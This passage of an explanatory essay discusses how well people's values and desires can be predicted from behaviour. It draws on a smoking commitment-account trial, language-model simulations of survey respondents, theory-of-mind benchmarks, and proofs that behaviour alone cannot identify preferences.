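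The word "bias" also assumes that Adam is making a mistake. The arithmetic shows only that he gives the present twice as much weight as the future. An economist who says that Adam really wants to quit is treating the preferences he has when he makes plans as his real ones. That is often right, but Watson's examples suggest that it isn't always. A man from a strictly teetotal family might plan every week to refuse wine at Friday dinner, drink it anyway and feel guilty, although on reflection he sees nothing wrong with wine. The numbers in the table could describe him too. To predict whether he would thank his host for locking the wine away, we need to know what he thinks when he is calm, and his record of plans and lapses doesn't show that.

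The model therefore doesn't need reflective values to predict what someone will do while their reasons for quitting, which it takes as given, stay the same. But an economist who uses it to decide which of a person's conflicting choices to respect is assuming something like a reflective value. It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone which desires a person stands by, as with the social media user who keeps scrolling on impulse.

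### A bank account for people who want to quit

Giné and colleagues offered real smokers a contract much like Adam's. Working with a bank on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines, they recruited 2,000 regular smokers and randomly selected 781 who could open a special savings account. Customers had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar, and could then add as much as they liked, but they couldn't withdraw anything for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned their money without interest, and if they failed, it gave the money to charity.

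A customer could lose money by signing but couldn't make any. A willing smoker would have no reason to sign, nor would anyone who considered only their next craving. Yet 83 people, or 11%, signed. On average, they put in about 550 pesos over the six months, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

Two-thirds of them failed the test, but the offer still seems to have helped some people stop. A year after the start, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposits at stake. In the group that hadn't received an offer, 9% to 15% passed, depending on how one counts the people who weren't tested. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among people who had been offered the account, including those who never opened one. The offers were assigned at random, so a stronger wish to quit among those who signed can't explain the difference. Another group received cards with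 pictures of blackened lungs and other harm from smoking, but the cards had no detectable effect.

The trial is good evidence that some people act on second-order desires. They put up money to defeat a craving they expected, which is the kind of threat against oneself that Dennett had in mind. People who said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke were also more likely to sign. This fits the idea of the sophisticated smoker, though the link was weaker after controlling for other differences. Some customers may have had simpler motives, such as getting rid of a persistent salesman. Fifty pesos is a small sum, and 90% of customers opened their account with exactly that amount.

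The trial gives less support for predicting *who* will sign from what people say they want. Before making the offer, the bank's staff asked each smoker a few questions and noted whether the person smelled of cigarettes. The approximate signing rates below are calculated from the published figures. The last row covers only the first two rounds of the trial, in which the smokers who would get a weekly visit from a deposit collector were chosen at random.

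| | Signed if yes | Signed if no |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop smoking now | 18% | 9% |
| Expects to quit within six months | 15% | 6% |
| Smells of cigarettes | 7% | 14% |
| Offered a weekly visit to collect deposits | 22% | 4% |

People who wanted to stop immediately were about twice as likely to sign as the others, but more than four-fifths of them didn't. Staff could predict who would sign about as well by smelling for smoke as by asking that question. The offer of a weekly visit from a collector made the biggest difference. It saved people a trip to the bank, and some may also have wanted the pressure of having to face the collector. All the answers and observations together explained only about 10% of the variation in who signed.

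But these questions were crude. Nobody asked the smokers why they wanted to quit, or whether they still wanted to after careful thought. Someone tired of being nagged and someone who had promised a dying father to quit would both have answered yes. The trial therefore shows that a quick statement of wanting to quit only weakly predicts what smokers will do, and leaves open how well one could predict their actions from a fuller knowledge of their values.

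Once people had signed, their deposits showed much more clearly who was likely to succeed. Those who passed the six-month test had made 21 deposits on average, compared with 7 for those who failed. Every customer who opened an account with more than the minimum passed, though there were only about nine. The model of present bias predicts this, since people with more to lose have a stronger reason to hold out. But customers chose how much to deposit, so the most determined people may have deposited more and also been more likely to quit. Either way, a black-box predictor could have made a good forecast from the first few weeks of bank records without considering anybody's values.

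### Saying that you want to quit

Some philosophers doubt that addicts' values differ from their cravings in the way Frankfurt assumed. According to a comment on University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy hold that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. The 83 people who risked their own money are some evidence against this doubt. But most of the 698 who turned down the account had also said they wanted to stop smoking some day, and their refusal is harder to interpret.

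A defender of black-box prediction could argue that talking is a kind of behaviour. If Adam often says that he hates being dependent on cigarettes, a predictor can learn when and to whom he says it, just as it learns when he smokes. On this view, it can forecast everything he will ever say about his values without attributing any to him.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a predictor must get people's values right as well as what they say and do. Watson himself accepts that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, this would count against their having it. Much of what people say about their values is also easy to predict. About 73% of the smokers who received the offer said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, so a predictor could have been right that often by always answering yes.

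But the objection concerns what a predictor has to forecast, and doesn't settle how best to forecast it. Marta could ask Adam whether he would take a pill that removed his craving, whether he would go on smoking if cigarettes were harmless, and whether he would mind if his nephew started. If he is afraid of cancer, he will probably say yes to all three. If he hates being dependent, he will probably say no to the harmless cigarettes. If he is a willing smoker, he will turn down the pill. Someone who knows which of these descriptions fits him can predict his answers to many questions that nobody has asked him. A black-box predictor could do the same with enough data on how similar smokers answer similar questions. As with the merging cars, the advantage of attributing desires is that the predictor needs less data.

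Predicting what people say is also different from predicting what they will do. Adam may tell his doctor that he is desperate to stop and tell his friends on the balcony that he enjoys every cigarette. Marta can predict both remarks from the company he is in, but to predict whether he will open the account, she has to decide how much weight to give each. Even a sincere report from him might not settle the matter. Wakeman's *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* cites psychological research suggesting that people can't observe their own mental processes. She also notes that different sets of attitudes can fit the same behaviour, which makes it unclear what would count as evidence of a second-order desire.

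Guilt is the hardest case for a predictor that relies on words. Marta can't tell from Adam's craving whether he will feel guilty after tonight's cigarette. His values are a better guide, but he might feel guilty merely because he grew up in a house where smoking was shameful. Then he may feel just as bad even after deciding that there is nothing wrong with an occasional cigarette. He may also never mention his guilt, in which case a predictor trained on what smokers say and do would have no evidence of it to learn from, though only Adam could notice its mistakes.

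## Simulated survey respondents: do language models use people's values to predict them?

Someone who has heard many smokers describe their guilt can better predict Adam's. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe such feelings, about smoking and nearly everything else. They are the most general predictors of people now available. The chess program Maia predicts only chess moves, but one language model can predict how someone will gamble, vote or answer a question about religion, without being given a list of human desires.

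### Centaur

The broadest test so far involves Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. This training scored Centaur only on predicting the choices, not the instructions around them.

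The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with theory-based models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Several of the theory-based models, including prospect theory and models of learning from rewards, are simple desire-based predictors, because they assume that people want gains and describe how people pursue them.

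Each score depends on the probability a predictor gave to the choice the person then made. The table converts the published scores into typical probabilities using a geometric mean, which confident mistakes lower sharply. For example, a predictor that gives 90% to one actual choice and 10% to the next averages 30%, which is worse than giving 50% to both.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Theory-based model |
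|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines, three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the theory-based models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also predicted well after changes that might have made a black-box predictor fail. One change was a new story with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was a slot-machine task with three options, when the training data only included such tasks with two options or more than three. The third was logical reasoning, which wasn't in the training data. In the merging experiment and the study of gambles, black-box methods did worse in unfamiliar situations. Centaur probably did better because Llama had already learned a lot about people from text. Even without the extra training, Llama predicted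 new participants almost as well as the theory-based models did.

These results count against the claim that a predictor needs built-in assumptions about desires. But Centaur didn't have to discover what participants wanted, because the transcripts include the instructions. A participant told to find treasure will mostly look for treasure. The experimenter supplies this temporary desire, and we can infer little from it about what the participant will want tomorrow.

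In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts. Centaur predicted their choices much better than a simple rule did: pick the product with more good ratings, and break ties with the most reliable expert. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, and found that people sometimes trusted one reliable expert over a majority. A new rule that combined the two considerations predicted about as well as Centaur. Since everyone presumably wanted the better product throughout, the improvement came from a better account of how they chose it.

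### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

Centaur's input for each forecast includes everything the participant has done so far, which makes the task easier than it sounds. Suppose someone plays the same slot machine as last time on 80% of turns. A program that always predicts "the same again" will be right 80% of the time, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play by itself in three tasks, and reported humanlike results. In one, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people well but simulates them poorly, even on a task from its training. The paper also used a card-sorting test that was new to Centaur, in which people must work out a rule and notice when it changes. A model designed for that test predicted people better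 than Centaur did. When Centaur sorted the cards itself, it kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

Other critics question what Centaur's accuracy shows about the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour indicates that a model works the way they do, and calls for a careful look at its training data. These are good objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they don't make it a worse predictor. As with Maia, accuracy alone doesn't show whether Centaur's forecasts rely on anything like a desire.

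Most language models that people use have had further training to make them helpful assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on Psych-201, a newer collection of experiments, and found that this training consistently made them match human behaviour less closely. Giving a model information about a participant also did not improve its predictions of what that participant would do. This second result matters more here, because knowing a person's values can help only if a model can use facts about individuals.

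### A thousand interviews

Models can use such facts in at least some areas. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later so the researchers could see how consistent each person's responses were.

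The researchers gave Claude different kinds of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed survey questions that mostly repeated other questions or the interview. In the table, the personality column gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, and the games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

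| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Personality | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | none | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

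Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. The best simulation scores 92% on this measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Demographics close about a twentieth of the gap, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds.

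It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from values. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answers to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answers to four in ten. In one of their examples, a participant mentions being a full-time student. Claude can infer that this person probably has no supervisor at work, but that inference relies on the person's circumstances, not their values. The length of the interviews matters little, since the simulations still matched 67.1% of survey answers when a random 80% of each interview was removed.

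The games should have been a better test of values. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else, so the choice depends on how much the player cares about money, fairness and the other person. But the interviews and surveys didn't make the simulations more accurate. The most accurate simulations used only demographics or the person's own paragraph, and even they did barely better than guessing the average for each game. The simulations with survey answers did slightly worse than that guess and tracked individual differences less closely than those based on demographics.

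One reason is that the simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. Claude seems to have started from something like Dennett's rational agent and not corrected enough. Park and colleagues suggest another reason. An interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose measuring how people would divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, to see whether this predicts who is generous when nobody is watching.

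### Digital twins and average error

A simulation of a particular person is often called a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and other topics. In the first tests, the twins' answers were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

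Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as sharing news, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 measures. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

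This measure can be high even when all the twins give the same answer. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all five twins answer 5, the average error is 1.2 and the accuracy is 80%, but their answers don't show who will answer higher than whom. If the twins answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the accuracy falls to 67%, although they rank everyone correctly. Correlation measures this second kind of success, so Peng and colleagues reported both.

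| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 0.2-point difference in accuracy between twins given hundreds of answers and twins given 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The hundreds of answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is weak and about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

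These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the tests differ. Park's simulations mostly predicted opinions and circumstances from other opinions and circumstances, while the twins were tested on new experiments. But Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations could distinguish individuals. The simulations based on demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. Those based on the interview and survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. A capable model with enough relevant information can evidently do more than describe a typical person.

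Simulations with less information or weaker models often fail to do even that. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to the European Social Survey. The average correlation within countries was 0.027, while a simple statistical model using age, gender, education, income and left-right position typically reached 0.21. The correlation was negative for whether people felt they could live comfortably on their income, so people the language model predicted would feel better off tended to feel slightly worse off.

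*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models predicted people's personality scores from texts those people had written. Many models achieved a low average error by predicting scores close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

### Demographics, values or past answers

To test whether values help, we need to give the same model different kinds of information about the same people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, did this for people who had rated things such as hateful comments, chatbot replies and moral dilemmas. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a *value profile*, a short description of the values that seemed to explain them. A second model predicted the person's other ratings from the profile, those same ratings,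 or demographics.

The researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much each kind of information improved the forecast. Suppose a model that knows nothing about Marta assigns her actual rating a probability of 50%. With her earlier ratings it assigns 60%, and with her value profile 57%. The profile's improvement is then ln(57/50) ÷ ln(60/50) = 72% of the improvement from the ratings.

In the four large datasets, profiles written by the strongest model preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. The profiles predicted better than demographics wherever the two could be compared, except on American political opinions, where knowing someone's party was very helpful. Past ratings predicted best, which is unsurprising because the profiles summarized those same ratings and could easily leave something out. These results show that a short description of someone's values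 can replace much of their rating record, but they don't show that a predictor with the record needs the description.

The value profiles didn't have to be unique to each person either. For political opinions and for judgements of whether a chatbot's reply was toxic, sorting people into two groups by value profile preserved more than half of the useful information. With eight groups, the forecasts were roughly as good as with a separate profile for each person.

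*ExpertIVS* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Its models were given accounts of people's values, based on their answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and then answered the survey on their behalf. They were right about 90.8% of the time, and 90.5% without demographic information, so demographics evidently add little once a model has direct evidence of someone's values. But the accounts were based on answers to the same questionnaire, which makes the test closer to recall than to prediction.

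### What people value and what they do

Psychologists have studied for decades how well people's values predict what they do, rather than what they say in ratings and surveys. Most of this work uses a theory by Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide people across different situations. His current questionnaire distinguishes 19 values, such as pleasure, tradition, personal safety, caring for people close to you and protecting nature.

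Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish *value traits* from *value states* in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. A value trait is how important something is to a person in general, which makes it a standing desire and often a reflective value. A value state is how important it is to them during a particular activity, so it is closer to a momentary want. Someone who cares deeply about helping others won't always be helping, but may respond more readily when a chance comes up.

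To measure value states, the researchers contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, they asked what the person had been doing for the last 15 minutes and how important nine values had been during that time. The answers can show which values people connect with an activity, but not whether anyone could have predicted the activity from those values, because participants reported both afterwards.

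People's values usually predict their behavior only weakly or moderately. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that express them. The relation was strong for excitement and tradition, moderate for pleasure, power, independence and concern for all people and nature, and only marginal for safety, conformity, achievement and kindness to those close to them. The relation may be weak for kindness because most people look after a sick relative whatever values they report. As with the waiter and his menu, the situation and the role already predict the act.

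A value also predicts behaviour better among people who hold it strongly. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that differences in how much people valued something were more closely related to their behaviour among people who valued it highly than among those who valued it little. Knowing which of two people cares more about nature therefore helps more if both care a great deal than if neither cares much. The study used self-reported behaviour, and people who see themselves as environmentally minded may overstate how often they act that way.

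Values may also affect choices mainly by affecting how attractive people find each option. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about imaginary situations and chose between two actions that expressed different values. Their values were related to how attractive they found each action and which one they chose. But once the researchers took attractiveness into account, values had no further effect on the choice.

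Suppose Marta can spend Saturday helping a neighbour move house or going to a concert. If we know how attractive she finds each option, we may not need to know her values to predict her choice. Her values are useful when nobody has asked her about the options, because they would let us estimate how attractive she will find these and others she hasn't yet faced.

The interview studies don't settle how much knowing a person's values would help a language model predict them. The surveys that Park and colleagues used cover opinions, circumstances and personality, but don't include a values questionnaire such as Schwartz's. A direct test would give the same model a person's demographics, Schwartz scores and interview in turn, and compare how well it predicts what the person does when something is at stake.

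### Mouldy crisps

A model may have information about what someone wants or believes, or have human values embedded in it in Wentworth's sense, without using them to make a forecast. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. This suggests that Centaur and people process a task somewhat similarly, but it doesn't identify anything in Centaur that represents a belief or a desire.

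Some evidence comes from asking a model about a person's state of mind and then about the action that should follow. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with help from language models. (ToM stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states and reason about them.) In one story, a can of crisps contains mould, and a shopper called Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

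Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Knows what Mary is aware of | Predicts what she does | Judges what she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All five models almost always answered correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Even when asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

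These mistakes involve beliefs more than desires. Reporting the crisps makes sense for someone who doesn't want to eat mould and knows it's there. The models' predictions fit the right desire but rely on a fact that only the reader knows. Dennett's recipe requires attributing both beliefs and desires, and someone who applied it to Mary would expect her to pay.

The models often already had the information about Mary's awareness that they needed to predict her behavior. When Gu and colleagues reminded a model of its own answer about Mary's awareness before asking what she would do, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. The reminder added no new facts to the story, although it hinted that Mary's awareness was relevant. General advice to consider everyone's mental state helped much less.

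Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three small models and still found a large gap. Llama-3.1-8B was right about awareness 99.4% of the time and about behaviour 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it further, to 69.7%. Showing it a solved example instead also improved its predictions of behaviour but worsened its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what such models can do, though it remains unclear whether the models already had all the knowledge they needed.

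Newer models don't always predict behaviour better. GPT-5, released almost a year after o1-preview, was less accurate. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed or closed in those. In models where it remains, the model's description of someone's state of mind is a poor guide to what it will predict they do. If Marta asks such a model whether Adam knows that his neighbour has thrown away his cigarettes, it may correctly say no, but then predict that he won't knock on her door.

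## Identical behaviour, opposite desires: what perfect prediction leaves undecided

Even if a future model could predict what anyone would do in any situation, its forecasts would not contain enough information to work out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, which stands for desires, and a planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A *policy* is what the person would do in every situation, and a planner and reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so watching for longer can't teach the observer anything new.

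### Four explanations for a cup of tea

Joan, a teacher at the school where Marta works, always picks tea over coffee in the staff room. The obvious explanation is that she likes tea more. Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives three others that fit her choices just as well. The numbers for the obvious explanation are invented.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
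| She prefers tea | 0.8 | 0.3 | Picks the higher number, apart from some human biases |
| She is indifferent and has a fixed routine | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the numbers are |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher number |
| She wants the opposite and always fails | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower number |

The same three explanations fit everything else Joan does. Suppose she takes coffee when the tea has run out, and knocks the cup over when her phone rings. If she is following a routine, the routine includes both actions. If she wants exactly what she does, she gets 1 point for taking the coffee and another for spilling it, so she never makes a mistake. If she wants the opposite of what she does, everything she does is a mistake.

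Multiplying all the rewards in the obvious explanation by −1, and having the planner choose as if they were unchanged, gives another explanation that predicts the same behaviour. In this one, Joan dislikes tea as much as she seemed to like it, and any bias that seemed to keep her from a good cup of tea actually kept her from drinking something she dislikes.

*Any* reward function is compatible with Joan's behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour anyway. Watching a rational person in enough different environments reduces most uncertainty in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this kind, because a new environment only adds more behaviour for the planner to reproduce.

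All these explanations make the same forecasts, and in one of them Joan wants nothing. So even perfect forecasts aren't evidence that a predictor has attributed the right desires to her. The differences between the explanations matter once somebody acts on her behalf. Suppose a machine fetches her drink, and its only information is that she has always chosen tea. If she hates tea, bringing it every day is the worst thing the machine could do. If it alternates between the two drinks, it will be wrong half the time whichever one she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee better, because for every strategy some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

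### Why simplicity doesn't help

Three of the explanations in the table look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

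Suppose the shortest program that produces Joan's behaviour takes a million bits. Setting every reward to zero and running that program might add 50 bits. Giving her a point for whatever the program does, and having her pick the option with the most points, might add 100. Adding two minus signs, so that she loses a point for whatever the program does and picks the lowest number, might take a few more. These contrived explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

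The obvious explanation also has to specify how irrational Joan is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices. To explain what these people want, we must also determine how much of each price came from the digits and how much from liking the goods.

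This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest. The obvious explanation may describe how Joan's brain really produces her behaviour and also be the shortest description of that behaviour, even if it is very complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that these judgements contain information the policy doesn't. But one of them could still match the shortest program.

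Even if it does, the mirror image is only a few bits longer. Adding two cancelling minus signs to an account of Joan reverses the desires it attributes to her, whereas adding them to a theory in physics changes nothing that a physicist wants to know.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time still ranks the contrived explanations among the simplest. A preference for simple reward functions favours the explanation in which Joan follows a routine and every reward is zero. A preference for simple planners favours the explanations in which she just picks the highest or lowest reward. One could require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, but that would still allow an explanation in which Joan follows a routine on weekdays and wants exactly what she does at weekends.

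To choose between the explanations, we need assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and we can't learn them from observation alone. For example, we might assume that people who have tried two drinks usually choose the one they enjoy more. The predictors in earlier sections had such assumptions built in. The model of the hungry student assumed that he walked efficiently towards food he liked, and the model of present bias treated Adam's extra concern for today as a fault in his planning, though it could be part of what he wants.

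### Tea, paw and hot coffee

Philosophers worried about rival interpretations long before this theorem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the problem from W. V. Quine's work on translation to Dennett. Dennett grants that radically different readings of the same behaviour are possible in theory, but he calls them "practically negligible" for humans.

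His reason is that people are connected to the world in so many ways. A thermostat has a state that we might call believing the room is too cold, but if we attached the device to a water tank, the same state would be about the water level. If we give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it will fit fewer other settings. He thinks that by the time we reach a person, only one reading of these states is left in practice.

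In a note, Dennett borrows an analogy with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded text is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated readings. If a sender moves every letter forward by the same number of places in the alphabet, the coded message UFB could mean "tea" (moved one place) or "paw" (moved five). But if the whole message is UFB QMFBTF, moving back one place gives "tea please", while moving back five gives "paw lhawoa", which rules out the second reading.

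But they settle it only because we assumed a simple key. If the sender could move each letter by a different amount, UFB QMFBTF might just as well mean "hot coffee", and a longer message would be no clearer.

The planner is like the key. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, even one as detailed as the behaviour it explains, so observing more behaviour never reduces the number of possible readings. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward only as far as he has to. Their conclusions differ because Dennett assumes that people mostly act in ways that serve their desires. On that assumption Joan wants tea, since otherwise she would fail every morning to get what she wants. Requiring a simple planner wouldn't be enough to identify her desires, because the planner that always picks the lower number is simple too.

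Dennett defends his assumption by saying that evolution made people rational. But natural selection works on what animals do, so it would not favour an animal that wanted food and found it over one that wanted to starve but always failed and ate just as well.

Dennett has a better defence in his account of what a desire is. If having a desire just means being predictable by someone who assumes rationality, there is no hidden fact about whether Joan really hates tea. He also notes that we could describe a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the desire to fit. The same objection applies to the routine and to the idea that Joan wants exactly what she does. Someone who had watched her for only a month couldn't use either to predict what she would do if offered hot chocolate. The objection doesn't apply to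 the mirror image, which gives the same prediction about hot chocolate as the obvious explanation, so only the assumption of rationality rules it out.

Milder disagreements remain even under that assumption. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of someone may be about equally good, and that when people deceive themselves there may be no fact about exactly what they want. Suppose Joan started drinking tea at a college with terrible coffee, and a week of good coffee would convert her to coffee. A perfect predictor would know this, but it could describe her either as discovering what she had wanted all along or as acquiring a new taste. Both descriptions make her reasonably rational. The difference is negligible for predicting what she drinks, as Dennett says, but it matters to a friend who wonders whether her present choice of tea is a mistake.

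### Rational behaviour, strange beliefs

Assuming that a person is perfectly rational rules out few readings of their behaviour if their beliefs can be anything. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops a mathematical framework, inspired by Dennett's stance, in which a reading of a system consists of an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The system is rational on that reading if, according to those beliefs, no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once.

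Every system can provably be interpreted as rational, though the interpretation may be trivial, such as one on which nothing the system does makes any difference.

They also prove that if chance plays no part in a system's behaviour, there is a reading on which *only* that behaviour is rational. Joan, for example, might believe that a single cup of coffee would destroy all hope of getting what she wants. No such reading exists for someone who tosses a coin between tea and coffee, because if tossing the coin is rational, always taking tea must be equally rational. In this sense, a reading can uniquely specify only deterministic behaviour. The converse doesn't hold, since many very different readings can specify the same behaviour. (The result about coins also assumes unlimited memory. For a forgetful agent, acting at random can be the single best policy.)

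So to conclude that Joan loves tea, Dennett's recipe needs both rationality and his rule that people mostly believe the relevant truths their experience has made available. That rule excludes a belief that coffee would be catastrophic. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which readings are better or more natural. It also leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They do show that an observer needn't start again after each new event, because a rational reading can always be updated to fit. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also assume it hasn't succeeded yet.

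### Newer results on recovering rewards

Most researchers who infer rewards assume that people are close to rational and understand their surroundings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even under these assumptions, behaviour doesn't settle the reward function. Suppose we give Joan 5 points whenever she enters the staff room and take 5 away whenever she leaves. If we ignore any delay between the two, her total for the day stays the same, and so do her best choices. An observer can't tell whether these points belong in her reward function, so researchers have to adopt a convention.

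For many purposes, a partly correct reward function is good enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from behaviour in sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones, even if it isn't fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also seeks an approximation, a reward that leads a player to respond to opponents in nearly the same way as the exact one would. Even that can be impossible to find if the observer sees the players use only one pair of strategies. All this work assumes that the agents are nearly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open, so it narrows their problem but doesn't solve it.

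Uncertainty about beliefs can make prediction itself fail. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know that it wants the best average outcome, reasons perfectly, and understands exactly how both treatments work for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two accounts of how blood pressure matters fit all the existing data:

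| Account the AI might believe | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 40% |

Since we can't tell which account the AI believes, we can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases the data do rule out some choices. Every real predictor faces this difficulty, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't, because it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

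### Predicting people without thinking as people do

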